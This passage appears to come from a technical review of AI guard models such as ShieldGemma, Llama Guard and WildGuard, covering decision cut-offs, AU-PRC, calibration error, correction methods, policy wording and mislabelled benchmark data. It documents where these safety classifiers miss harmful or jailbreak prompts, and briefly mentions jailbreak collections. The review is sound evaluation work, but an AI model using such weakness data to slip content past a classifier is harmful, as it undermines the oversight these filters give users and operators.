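A second laboratory also found the two sizes similar at ranking harmful content above safe content. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages with matching English versions, reports AU-PRC on general English prompts of 83.1 for the 2B model and 86.0 for the 9B. On the matching responses, the 2B model scored 79.1 and the 9B 78.2. The cut-off therefore probably explains much of the 2B model's low recall in outside tests, but less of the 9B model's.

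### Whether 0.5 is a sensible default

Tasawong and colleagues calculated F1 at cut-offs across the full range. For both ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 peaked at a cut-off around 0.1 and fell as the cut-off rose. They conclude that testing at 0.5 may significantly understate what these models can do. Two of the five researchers work at Google, but the finding helps Meta's model as much as Google's. Results for Gemma 3 27B, a general chatbot model that they prompted to act as a guard, barely changed with the cut-off, and it flagged too much at nearly every setting.

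Some of this comes from F1 itself, because a cut-off of 0.5 is usually too high for the best F1 even when the probabilities are perfectly accurate. F1 is twice the number of correct flags, divided by the number of flags plus the number of harmful prompts. Flagging one more prompt adds 1 to the denominator and, if the prompt has a probability q of being harmful, an average of 2q to the numerator. F1 rises only if 2q is greater than the current F1, so the best cut-off for true probabilities is half the best F1. For a guard with a best F1 of 0.8, the best cut-off is 0.4.

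A peak at 0.1 is much lower than this rule would predict, so the scores understated how likely prompts were to be harmful. If the best F1 in the sweep was about 0.8, prompts scoring near 0.1 were harmful about 40% of the time.

The result doesn't hold for every dataset. Two of the benchmark's three parts contain roughly equal numbers of safe and harmful items, which favours a low cut-off. On ToxicChat, where 13% of prompts are harmful, ShieldGemma 9B's score was only about a point lower with a cut-off of 0.5.

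The cut-off that gives the best F1 may also be the wrong one for a company. Suppose the company considers a miss k times as bad as a false alarm. If the scores are true probabilities, it should flag any message that scores above 1 / (1 + k). This cut-off is 0.5 when the two errors are equally bad, 0.17 when a miss is five times as bad, and just under 0.05 when it is 20 times as bad.

### The dispute over AU-PRC

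Bassani and Sanchez left AU-PRC out of GuardBench because it hid low recall and because it requires probabilities, which makes it awkward for comparing closed models. Kang and colleagues dropped it only because services such as Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails return a decision without a usable score.

The practical objection doesn't apply to open models. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guard models for one local linguistic setting, notes that these models output a word at a fixed cut-off. Its researchers recover a score by converting that word's log-probability to a probability, then use AU-PRC to compare their fine-tuned guard with its base model. They also report the false-alarm rate because, when they ran guards for real users, false alarms substantially worsened the service and raised maintenance costs.

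The objection about recall is stronger. ShieldGemma 2B's AU-PRC of 90.9 on SafeRLHF looks excellent, but its F1 there implies that it caught only 15% to 18% of the harmful answers at a cut-off of 0.5. This estimate assumes that about half the answers were harmful and that the model's flags were at least as accurate as random ones. Anyone who left the cut-off at 0.5 would get that recall and could not have predicted it from the AU-PRC.

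Tasawong and colleagues defend AU-PRC because it doesn't depend on the cut-off, and their sweep shows how much a fixed cut-off can distort results. AU-PRC is therefore a good measure of how well a model separates harmful from harmless text, and it shows what tuning the cut-off could achieve. But readers also need recall and false alarms at a stated cut-off to see what the model does as supplied.

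### What calibration measures

A guard model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Among verdicts given with 90% confidence, nine in ten should be correct. Confidence means the probability the model gives its chosen verdict, so a score of 0.1 counts as a "safe" verdict with 90% confidence.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. The tester sorts the predictions into M groups by confidence and calculates

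ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of predictions in group m, N is the total, and the last two terms are the group's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a guard makes 100 predictions. In 80 of them its confidence averages 95%, and 68 (85%) are right. In the other 20 its confidence averages 65%, and 12 (60%) are right. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09, or 9%.

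A guard can have a low ECE and still miss many harmful messages. If 2% of messages are harmful, a program that calls everything safe with 98% confidence has an ECE of zero and catches nothing. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested guards and general chatbot models on the same items, about 200 from each benchmark, with harmful and harmless items in nearly equal numbers. Of the five chatbot models in the main ranking, OLMo 2 7B had the lowest ECE, 12.7%, but also missed the largest share of harmful items, 54%.

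### The first broad study

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) was the first broad study of calibration in guard models. The team, which is not the one behind *GuardReasoner*, tested nine guard models, including WildGuard and the first three Llama Guards, on 12 datasets. They left out ShieldGemma because it checks one rule per run, which they thought made public datasets with other policies unsuitable.

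Average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts was 14.4% for WildGuard, 16.1% for Llama Guard 3 and 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. Liu and colleagues treat anything above 10% as poor. On responses, average ECE was 18.8% for WildGuard, 24.0% for Llama Guard 3 and 22.7% for the first Llama Guard. MD-Judge had the lowest ECE on responses, at 11.4%.

The differences on prompts depend heavily on two of the seven datasets, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, which contain only harmful prompts. The last column below gives the average without them.

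| Model | Average prompt ECE, all seven sets | Average, five mixed sets |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 18.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 19.2 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 20.7 |
| Llama Guard (first version) | 28.5 | 19.7 |

The four models are within three points of one another on the mixed sets. WildGuard leads mostly because it flags nearly every prompt in the two all-harmful sets with high confidence. The first Llama Guard missed half of the HarmBench prompts and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 68.1% on that set.

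Liu and colleagues attribute the poor calibration mainly to overconfidence. On the WildGuardTest prompts, most verdicts by WildGuard, the original Llama Guard and Llama Guard 3 had a confidence of 90% to 100%. Llama Guard 3 was wrong on about 18% of these prompts. Most of its errors were harmful prompts it called safe. It missed 34.9% of the harmful prompts and flagged 4.4% of the harmless ones.

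Underconfidence also contributes to some of the results. Llama Guard 3 was right on 99 of the 100 SimpleSafetyTests prompts but had an ECE of 7.6%. Confidence never exceeds 100%, so overconfidence alone can't raise ECE above the share of wrong verdicts, which was 1% here. Most of the error must therefore come from correct verdicts given with too little confidence.

The same reasoning applies to the study's best-known result. Liu and colleagues tested the guards on HarmBench requests rewritten by jailbreak methods, and WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. If all of those prompts were harmful, as HarmBench's are by design, WildGuard caught about 87% of them. Overconfidence can then account for at most 13 points of its ECE, so at least 21 must come from correct flags with low confidence. Many of these flags were only just above the cut-off, so a user who raised it to reduce false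 alarms could lose many of them.

The other guards did worse on the same prompts, with ECEs from 40.4% to 69.3%, including 46.2% for Llama Guard 3. The researchers split the rewritten prompts into three length bands to check whether length was responsible. Results were similar in each band, although Llama Guard 3's ECE fell from 49.6% on the shortest prompts to 33.4% on the longest.

Every guard had a lower ECE on the responses to these attacks, but it varied with the chatbot that wrote the responses. WildGuard's ranged from 9.2% on Qwen's responses to 37.3% on Koala's. Each chatbot's group contains only 33 to 69 responses, and small samples tend to inflate ECE, so part of the spread is probably noise.

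Liu and colleagues also looked for causes by giving the guards only a space, then only the word "unsafe". The first Llama Guard's probability of "safe" dropped from 75.5% to 18.2%, and Llama Guard 3's from 90.5% to 53.1%. WildGuard's fell only from 99.5% to 92.0%. When they replaced a chatbot's answer with a space, Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% after a safe prompt and 16.4% after an unsafe one. A guard's confidence in its verdict on an answer therefore depends partly on the prompt.

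### Newer measurements, with ShieldGemma included

Lek and colleagues supplied the missing calibration results for ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4. The table shows the average ECE over seven datasets and the ECE on three of them. The last column gives the average negative log-likelihood (NLL), which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. All values are multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

| Model | Average ECE | ToxicChat | BeaverTails | PHTest | Average NLL |
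|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5 | 7.7 | 26.6 | 7.5 | 47.4 |
| WildGuard | 10.9 | 8.0 | 12.7 | 23.8 | 47.9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 11.9 | 2.5 | 21.1 | 13.4 | 40.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.7 | 11.8 | 27.1 | 7.0 | 168.7 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 16.1 | 4.2 | 35.5 | 12.1 | 50.8 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 19.8 | 9.5 | 42.4 | 6.4 | 64.2 |

Of the 13 models in the test, only LLaDA-Guard, the testers' own model, had a lower average expected calibration error (ECE) than Llama Guard 3, at 8.8. A model's ECE can vary widely between datasets. ShieldGemma 9B has the lowest ECE of any model on ToxicChat, which fits the finding that 0.5 is close to its best cut-off there. WildGuard does worst on PHTest's harmless prompts, where it raises many false alarms. ShieldGemma 2B has the lowest ECE on PHTest because it labels almost everything safe, which is nearly always correct on that set. The same tendency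 gives it the highest ECE on BeaverTails.

Llama Guard 4's ECE is unremarkable, but its NLL is more than 2.5 times any other tested model's. NLL is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so a wrong verdict contributes 4.6 to the sum at 99% confidence and 9.2 at 99.99%. Llama Guard 4 must be making some mistakes with almost complete certainty, which has little effect on ECE because 99% and 99.99% count nearly the same in its calculation.

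Calibration results are harder to reproduce than F1. For Llama Guard 3 on OpenAI's set and ToxicChat, the error rates Liu and colleagues reported imply F1 scores of 78.9 and 54.2, almost identical to the 79.1 and 54.0 that Lek and colleagues measured. But Liu's team reported ECEs of 13.9% and 14.5%, while Lek's team reported 7.1% and 7.7%. WildGuard's ECE on ToxicChat was 19.8% in one study and 8.0% in the other. The two teams may have read the probabilities or grouped the predictions differently. ECEs from different papers should not be compared, and small differences within one paper mean little.

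Hu found that guards were better calibrated than general chatbot models. The guards' average expected calibration error was 13% on benchmarks that did not overlap with their training data, compared with 20.5% for the chatbot models. But ShieldGemma 9B missed 50.2% of the harmful items, and Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5%.

Poor calibration matters most to companies that send uncertain cases to human reviewers. Tasawong and colleagues labelled items "sensitive" if they might upset some groups or if annotators could not agree on them, and expected guards to give these items middling scores. ShieldGemma 9B, Llama Guard 3 and Gemma 3 tended to score them as clearly safe or clearly harmful. A reviewer who saw only messages with scores between 0.3 and 0.7 would therefore miss many of the items that most needed a human decision.

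### Three ways to correct the probabilities

Liu and colleagues tried three corrections that do not require retraining the guard.

ShieldGemma's formula already includes temperature scaling, but Google sets the temperature, T, to 1, which has no effect. To apply it, a tester finds the T that minimises negative log-likelihood on a set of labelled examples, then divides the model's raw outputs for the two verdict words by T before converting them into probabilities. A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer to 0.5. With T = 2, for example, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81.

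Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. The tester gives the guard an input without content, such as a space, and records the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". For each real message, the tester divides the guard's two probabilities by the recorded ones and rescales the results to add up to 1. Llama Guard 3 gives a space probabilities of 90.5% for "safe" and 9.5% for "unsafe". If it gives a message a 0.20 probability of "unsafe", the divisions give 0.20 / 0.095 = 2.11 for "unsafe" and 0.80 / 0.905 = 0.88 for "safe", and rescaling raises the "unsafe" probability to 0.70.

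Batch calibration works the same way but replaces the empty input with the average probabilities over a batch of real, unlabelled messages. Liu and colleagues used each whole test set as a batch.

The table shows average ECE in per cent before and after each correction.

| Model and task | Original | Temperature scaling | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, prompts | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 |
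| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 |
| Llama Guard (first version), prompts | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 29.1 |
| WildGuard, responses | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 18.6 |
| Llama Guard 3, responses | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 | 23.7 |
| Llama Guard (first version), responses | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 | 20.5 |

None of the corrections brought any of these averages below 14%. Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration for prompts, except with WildGuard, and temperature scaling for responses.

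The way contextual calibration works explains the exception. After the correction, a message counts as harmful if its original score is higher than that of the empty input, a single space. For Llama Guard 3, this moves the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.095, close to the value at which Tasawong and colleagues found its best F1. WildGuard gives the space only a 0.5% probability of being unsafe, so its cut-off falls to 0.005, and it flags even a message to which it originally gave a 1% probability. WildGuard's ECE fell to 0.2% on SimpleSafetyTests and 0.1% on HarmBench, where every prompt is harmful, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's set, where most of the texts are harmless.

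Contextual calibration cut Llama Guard 3's expected calibration error (ECE) on the rewritten HarmBench requests from 46.2% to 36.3%, and WildGuard's from 34.9% to 26.2%. These results are weaker evidence for the method because all the prompts are harmful, so raising every score automatically reduces the error.

Batch calibration moves the cut-off to the batch's average score, so the cut-off depends on how many messages in the batch are harmful. On HarmBench, where all of them are, the average is high, and WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 6.3% to 30.6%. In live traffic, where harmful messages are rare, the average would be very low, and the method would probably flag many harmless messages.

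Temperature scaling is safer because it never changes a verdict at a cut-off of 0.5, but that also means it can't recover a harmful message missed at that cut-off. For example, a harmful prompt with a score of 0.10 rises to 0.32 at T = 3 and is still not flagged. Hu used temperature scaling to reduce the ECE of six general chatbot models by factors of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any false alarms or misses.

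The examples used to choose the temperature T also matter. Liu and colleagues mostly chose T on XSTest and applied it everywhere, but they also tried choosing it on 100 examples from WildGuard's training data. On WildGuardTest prompts, Llama Guard 3's ECE was 20.5% before scaling, 20.4% with the XSTest temperature and 16.4% with the WildGuard one. On responses, the figures were 11.1%, 13.0% and 8.6%.

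### What tuning on local data can recover

A company can avoid most of these problems by choosing the cut-off on its own messages. The simplest method starts with the false-alarm rate it can accept. For a rate of about 1%, the company scores 1,000 ordinary messages, has people read the highest-scoring ones and set aside any that are harmful, and places the cut-off so that about ten harmless messages score above it. This works whether or not the scores are true probabilities.

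Recall is harder to measure. If 2% of traffic is harmful, 1,000 random messages contain about 20 harmful ones. A guard that catches 16 of them has a measured recall of 80%, but its true recall could be from about 56% to 94%. The company would need to add harmful examples from past incidents or public datasets, and keep some of them out of the tuning to check the result.

A company that wants true probabilities also has to allow for how rare harmful messages are. If it calibrates a guard on data that is half harmful, a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of harm in that data. In traffic that is 2% harmful but otherwise similar, a message with the same score has only about a 16% chance of being harmful. Adjusting for this doesn't change the order of the messages, but without the adjustment, a cut-off calculated from how serious false alarms and missed harmful messages are would be wrong.

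How much a company gains from tuning the cut-off depends on the model. ShieldGemma 2B has the most to gain, since it ranks content fairly well but performs poorly at 0.5. ShieldGemma 9B would gain little on prompts like those in ToxicChat and probably more on chatbot answers. On BeaverTails, where 57% of the answers are harmful, its F1 at 0.5 is 68.8, lower than the 73 that a program flagging everything would get. Tuning is unlikely to make Llama Guard 3 work well on prompts like ToxicChat's, where its AU-PRC was 57.9 compared with 80.0 for ShieldGemma 9B. It scores too many harmless prompts there above harmful ones, so a lower cut-off would flag both.

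## Which rules the model is given and what the test counts as harmful

A better cut-off doesn't help when a guard model and a test set define harm differently. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a steamy romance scene between two consenting adults. Artificial Analysis lists that request as safe in the policy it wrote for gpt-oss-safeguard. Google's *ShieldGemma* paper defines sexually explicit content to include material aimed at causing arousal, so a model that applies that definition correctly may well flag the request. If the test set labels the request safe, that flag counts as a false alarm.

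WildGuard and Llama Guard normally run with a fixed template set by their developers, but the tester must choose ShieldGemma's rules. In a comparison of the three, ShieldGemma's results therefore depend more on the tester's choices.

The test sets vary just as much. According to *GuardSet-X* (2025), many guard benchmarks use ad hoc lists of risks, and the same category can mean different things in different fields.

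### The rules that testers gave ShieldGemma

Google's own researchers used all six of their harm types as the rules for ToxicChat and OpenAI's eight definitions for OpenAI's test set. The rules differed partly because OpenAI's labels have a separate category for self-harm and ShieldGemma does not.

Alibaba's paper *YuFeng-XGuard* used the rules from Google's paper throughout. IBM's researchers used only the rule on dangerous content. The table shows ShieldGemma 9B's F1 in each case. Google's figures are optimal F1, which gives them a small advantage.

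| Tester | Rules | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Six harm types for ToxicChat, OpenAI's definitions for OpenAI's set | 69.4 | 82.1 |
| Alibaba | Rules from Google's paper | 72.0 | 79.6 |
| IBM | Dangerous content only | 18.1 | 23.4 |

Leaving out whole kinds of harm lowered ShieldGemma's scores by more than 50 points on both sets. By contrast, Google's use of OpenAI's definitions seems to have helped little, since Alibaba's researchers came within three points of Google's result without them.

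Google's paper contains a long and a short version of its rules, so "the rules from Google's paper" could mean either. The long definition of hate speech includes age and veteran status among the protected grounds, and it allows positive references to protected groups. The short rule in the training template omits both grounds and the allowance for positive references. An insult aimed at old people in general would break the long version but not the short one.

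### What it costs to combine rules

A tester who checks several rules and flags a message that breaks any of them also adds up the false alarms. If each of n checks wrongly flags a share f of harmless messages, and their mistakes are independent, the share of harmless messages flagged at least once is

1 − (1 − f)^n

With a false-alarm rate of 2% per check, four checks together flag 7.8% of harmless messages, six flag 11.4% and fifteen flag 26.1%.

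Suppose 20 of every 1,000 messages are harmful and the guard catches 16 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, it also flags about 20 harmless messages, so nearly half of its flags are correct. At 11.4%, the combined rate for six checks, it flags about 112 harmless messages, and one flag in eight is correct. To bring the combined rate back down to 2%, the tester would need a rate of about 0.34% per check. This would require a stricter cut-off for every rule, which would let more harmful messages through.

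In practice the mistakes overlap, because an innocent joke that triggers the hate speech rule may also trigger the harassment rule. In Google's tests, GPT-4 classified 76% of the hate speech examples as harassment too. The combined false alarm rate would stay at 2% if all six checks made the same mistakes, and rise to 12% if no two flagged the same harmless message.

Taking the highest probability, as Google does, can also understate the chance that an ambiguous message breaks at least one rule. Suppose a message scores 0.10 on each of six rules, and the scores are accurate and independent. The chance that it breaks at least one rule is 1 − 0.9^6, or 47%, but its overall score is still 0.10. When the individual scores are accurate, the highest one never overstates this chance.

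One broad rule avoids both problems and needs only one run per message. But Google trained ShieldGemma with a separate definition for each type of harm, so a rule that lists ten harms at once is unlike those used in training.

### The Artificial Analysis comparison

Artificial Analysis chose the single broad rule. Its comparison used 7,232 prompts: 1,699 from WildGuardTest, 5,083 from ToxicChat and 450 from XSTest. It scored only prompts and converted each model's output into a safe or unsafe verdict. It then averaged the three F1 scores with equal weight, so XSTest's 450 prompts count as much as ToxicChat's 5,083.

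The firm divided the models into four groups according to how much text it had to supply:

- Llama Guard 3 and 4, Qwen3Guard and some of NVIDIA's models ran with their built-in templates and no added instructions.
- WildGuard and two other NVIDIA models ran with the template their developers had published.
- ShieldGemma 9B, Granite Guardian and gpt-oss-safeguard ran with policies that Artificial Analysis wrote.
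- Two general-purpose gpt-oss models ran with a short instruction to act as classifiers.

Artificial Analysis kept each policy the same across all three datasets. That is closer to how a company would use a guard than Google's practice of changing the rules to suit the test set.

However, the policies in the third group differed in detail and scope. The gpt-oss-safeguard policy has definitions, nine kinds of violation and six worked examples, while ShieldGemma's has two sentences under the title "No Dangerous Content". Granite Guardian's criterion, unlike ShieldGemma's, includes jailbreak attempts. Differences in these models' results could therefore come from the policies as well as the models.

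Artificial Analysis says its rule covers more than ShieldGemma's four advertised categories, making the task "broader, not easier". The rule also permits benign fictional and educational discussion. This should reduce false alarms on XSTest but could lower recall on WildGuardTest, where some harmful requests are set in invented scenarios.

*YuFeng-XGuard* gives F1 scores for the same three datasets, with Google's rules in ShieldGemma's prompt. The last column averages those scores with equal weights, as Artificial Analysis does.

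| Model | WildGuardTest | ToxicChat | XSTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 87.4 | 64.1 | 94.8 | 82.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.8 | 48.4 | 88.4 | 70.2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 52.9 | 72.0 | 82.8 | 69.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 71.5 | 42.6 | 83.3 | 65.8 |

ShieldGemma is the best of the four models on ToxicChat and by far the worst on WildGuardTest. WildGuardTest covers 13 kinds of risk, including leaks of private information, for which Google wrote no ShieldGemma rule. WildGuard has an advantage on two of the three datasets, because its developers created WildGuardTest and modelled part of their training data on XSTest.

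Replacing one dataset changes the ranking. With OpenAI's dataset in place of WildGuardTest, ShieldGemma averages 78.1, WildGuard 77.1, Llama Guard 3 71.9 and Llama Guard 4 66.5. ShieldGemma goes from 13 points behind WildGuard to one point ahead, although the models, rules and laboratory are the same.

### Changing the whole template

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, measured how running a guard with the wrong template affects its accuracy. As part of a wider study of jailbreaks, Young ran five guards with seven templates each, six named after existing guard models and one minimal and generic. The test had 1,445 prompts, 935 of them harmful. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

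| Model | Own template | Lowest | Highest | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85.8 | 85.8 | 86.8 | 1.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 81.1 | 81.1 | 82.3 | 1.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.2 | 59.1 | 62.4 | 3.3 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 60.4 | 54.3 | 61.1 | 6.8 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.2 | 48.6 | 69.3 | 20.7 |
| Flag everything | 64.7 | – | – | – |

ShieldGemma 2B did worst with the generic template and best with the one named after Prompt Guard, Meta's jailbreak detector. The second result may reflect the test material, since 700 of the 935 harmful prompts came from two collections of jailbreaks. Merely telling a chatbot to ignore its restrictions doesn't clearly break a rule on hate speech or dangerous content. A template for detecting jailbreaks would suit those prompts better than Google's own template.

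Qwen3Guard's one-point range is close to the random variation between runs. Its accuracy with its own template here was half a point higher than the 85.3% in the study's main results, and ShieldGemma 2B's was 0.8 points higher. Young interprets Qwen3Guard's stability as a sign that it learned general concepts of safety rather than the structure of one prompt. It is also possible that Qwen3Guard's built-in template supplied its usual instructions whatever text Young added.

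Young links stability to accuracy because the two most accurate models were also the most stable. The evidence is weak with only five models, and Llama Guard 3 1B is a partial exception, since it was fairly stable but right only about 60% of the time.

The test changed the output format along with the rules, so it cannot show how much a rule's wording alone matters. Some of the loss may also come from answers that Young's software could not read as a verdict, as happened with 13% to 21% of the Nemotron model's outputs. Young did not run the template test on ShieldGemma 9B, WildGuard or Llama Guard 3 8B, so the 20-point range applies only to the smallest ShieldGemma. Even with its best template, that model scored more than 11 points below Granite Guardian.

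### Harms that the rules leave out

Harsh and colleagues, who ranked ShieldGemma 2B eleventh of 14 models overall, also report recall for each type of harm. The table gives their results in per cent for five of the models.

| Type of harm | ShieldGemma 2B | Llama Guard 4 | WildGuard | Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | gpt-oss-safeguard 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 96.0 | 81.5 | 96.0 | 93.1 | 61.3 |
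| Violence | 69.7 | 80.7 | 96.9 | 95.6 | 36.5 |
| Hate speech | 65.0 | 32.8 | 81.1 | 70.8 | 34.1 |
| Sexual content | 64.3 | 29.7 | 72.9 | 83.0 | 26.8 |
| Health misinformation | 54.8 | 57.4 | 77.8 | 73.8 | 22.0 |
| Threats | 34.3 | 20.5 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 11.4 |
| Harassment | 16.5 | 18.6 | 70.4 | 75.9 | 22.9 |
| Profanity | 14.4 | 12.1 | 56.0 | 85.0 | 8.6 |

ShieldGemma 2B caught 96% of the self-harm items but only 14% of the profanity. Google's rule on dangerous content covers instructions for suicide, and none of the four released rules covers swearing. A company that doesn't mind swearing would not count most of those misses as errors. The same applies to Llama Guard 4, whose 14 default categories do not include profanity.

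The Nemotron model's results support this explanation. NVIDIA's 23 categories include separate ones for profanity, harassment and threats, and the model caught 85% of the profanity.

But missing rules explain only part of the result, because ShieldGemma 2B did almost as badly on harassment, for which Google does have a rule. The source of the data probably matters too. All 173 self-harm items came from BeaverTails, where people had labelled them. Most of the harassment, threats and profanity came from RealToxicityPrompts, where the Perspective API's scores decided the labels. The gap between 96% and 14% therefore reflects a difference in labelling as well as in the type of harm.

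Harsh and colleagues suggest another explanation for Llama Guard 4's misses, which is that it matches keywords without understanding the text. It missed 18.9% of the harm they call explicit and 83.0% of the harm they call implicit. The first figure is the average for violence and self-harm, and the second is very close to the average for harassment, profanity and threats. But profanity is an odd thing to call implicit, and a model that matched keywords should catch swear words easily. Llama Guard 4's list of categories and the source of the labels explain the pattern better.

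A guard model can still have low recall when its rules match the test's categories. Harsh and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard policies written for their own categories, but it caught only 9% of the profanity and 11% of the threats. They do not specify which rules they gave ShieldGemma.

*YuFeng-XGuard* includes two tests of whether models follow new instructions. In the first, the researchers added rules for an online shop, such as a ban on items that infringe intellectual property. gpt-oss-safeguard caught 64% of the violations, and 99% of its flags were correct. In the second, they widened or narrowed existing categories. gpt-oss-safeguard caught 95% of the violations, but only 52% of its flags were correct. Alibaba's own model had a higher F1 score in both the first test (0.91 compared with 0.77) and the second (0.75 compared with 0.67), though it had been trained on this kind of task.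 Testers who rewrite a policy therefore cannot assume that the model will apply the new version, especially when the change makes a rule narrower. The tests left out ShieldGemma and Llama Guard, although both accept new rules.

### A verdict between safe and unsafe

Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", and the tester has to decide how to count it. The 4B version ranked first on recall in the test by Harsh and colleagues because they counted this label as unsafe. It would have ranked tenth if they had counted it as safe.

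| "Controversial" counts as | Recall | Precision | F1 | Safe items flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 84.0 | 68.8 | 75.6 | 46 | 69 |
| Safe | 46.8 | 89.1 | 61.3 | 7 | 70 |

The last two columns can be calculated from recall, precision and the size of the dataset. Balanced accuracy is only slightly higher when the label counts as safe. Counting it as safe would move Qwen3Guard up from seventh place to fifth on balanced accuracy, but down nine places on recall.

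Based on the recall and precision figures, counting "controversial" items as unsafe adds about 16,200 correct flags and 14,100 false alarms. About 53% of these items were therefore labeled harmful, nearly the same as the 54.7% in the whole dataset. In this test, a "controversial" verdict was almost no help in predicting whether an item's label would be "safe" or "unsafe".

Harsh and colleagues count the label as unsafe because, they argue, a live system must either block or allow a message, and the extra catches outweigh the false alarms. It's true that a live system must do one or the other, but that doesn't settle which way to count the label. Whether the extra catches outweigh the false alarms depends on what share of the text a company receives is harmful. At the rates in this test, if 2% of items were harmful, counting the label as unsafe would add about 52 false alarms for each extra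 harmful item caught.

*YuFeng-XGuard* reports F1 for the 8B version of Qwen3Guard under both settings.

| Test set | "Controversial" counts as safe | "Controversial" counts as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 81.3 | 63.7 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 81.1 | 68.1 |
| Aegis | 81.8 | 88.7 |
| S-Eval | 72.7 | 86.6 |
| Average, ten prompt sets | 78.1 | 77.7 |

The average barely changes, but individual scores rise or fall by up to 18 points. ToxicChat and OpenAI's set label more borderline text as harmless, while Aegis and S-Eval label more of it as harmful. A guard that can only answer "harmful" or "harmless" draws the line between them in one fixed place, so it will do well on some of these sets and badly on others. ShieldGemma 9B scored 72.0 on ToxicChat and 79.6 on OpenAI's set, but 57.1 on S-Eval. WildGuard scored 64.1 on ToxicChat, 72.3 on OpenAI's set, 87.6 on Aegis and 79.8 on S-Eval.

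### Corrected labels

Some labels are wrong under any definition of harm. Even a few errors can distort scores when harmful items are rare. Suppose 3% of the labels in ToxicChat's shorter test set were wrong, with half of the errors marking harmless prompts as harmful and half marking harmful prompts as harmless. A guard that judged every prompt correctly would then have an F1 of only about 88.

Liu and colleagues, who developed the GuardReasoner guard models, tried to correct such errors. They sampled items that GuardReasoner 8B had got wrong according to the original labels and asked three annotators to relabel them. The annotators could see the model's verdict and explanation. They agreed with one another 93.8% of the time, and a majority vote settled the rest. The table gives F1 before and after the corrections.

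| Model and task | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner 8B, prompts | 81.1 | 89.9 |
| GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning, prompts | 78.0 | 81.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, prompts | 68.5 | 69.4 |
| GuardReasoner 8B, responses | 81.2 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, responses | 77.0 | 80.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, responses | 65.0 | 66.9 |

The order of the models stayed the same on these averages, but GuardReasoner's lead over Llama Guard 3 on prompts grew from 12.6 to 20.6 points. On OpenAI's set, the order reversed. With the original labels, Llama Guard 3 scored 79.7, GPT-4o 76.8 and GuardReasoner 72.0. With the corrected labels, GuardReasoner scored 83.4, GPT-4o 77.8 and Llama Guard 3 77.7.

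This procedure could only raise GuardReasoner's score, because the annotators reviewed only its apparent mistakes, and each label they changed turned one of those mistakes into a correct answer. They did not look for wrong labels that matched its verdicts, and correcting those would have lowered its score. Seeing the model's explanation may also have influenced them. A fair check would use a random sample of items and hide every model's verdict from the annotators.

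The corrections still suggest that the labels contain many errors. On ToxicChat, they raised GuardReasoner's F1 from 78.8 to 90.0, or from 54 errors to 22 for every 100 correct flags. Even if the annotators accepted the model's explanations too readily, they are unlikely to be wrong about most of these cases.

Liu and colleagues did not rescore ShieldGemma or WildGuard. The result for OpenAI's set matters most for those two models, because ShieldGemma 9B's lead over WildGuard on the two public datasets in Google's comparison came entirely from that set. About two-thirds of GuardReasoner's training examples came from WildGuard's training data, and with the original labels GuardReasoner and WildGuard had nearly the same F1 on OpenAI's set, 72.0 and 72.1. They may have made many of the same apparent mistakes. If so, correcting the labels would also raise WildGuard's score and shrink or remove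 ShieldGemma's lead, but checking this would require rescoring both ShieldGemma and WildGuard.

Alibaba's researchers ran into the same problem when they combined public datasets to train YuFeng-XGuard. They relabelled the examples under one policy, found many whose label changed between safe and unsafe, and discarded conflicting examples, about 10% of the data.

### GuardZoo

Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, relabelled test data on a much larger scale. Their benchmark, GuardZoo, contains 32,460 items from nine datasets, including Aegis 2.0, WildGuard's data, ToxicChat, BeaverTails and OpenAI's set. They merged the datasets' categories into 15 and discarded the old labels.

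Three language models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then labelled each item separately. Mo and colleagues accepted a label only when all three agreed on whether the item was harmful and on its categories, which happened for 20,133 items. Trained annotators decided the other 12,327, or 38%. The models disagreed about whether an item was harmful less often than that, because a disagreement over categories alone also sent an item to the annotators. More than a third of the harmful items ended up in two or more categories.

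This method avoids the bias in GuardReasoner's corrections because none of the guards under test helped choose which items to review. But the annotators saw only the disputed items, so if all three language models made the same mistake, it stayed in the data.

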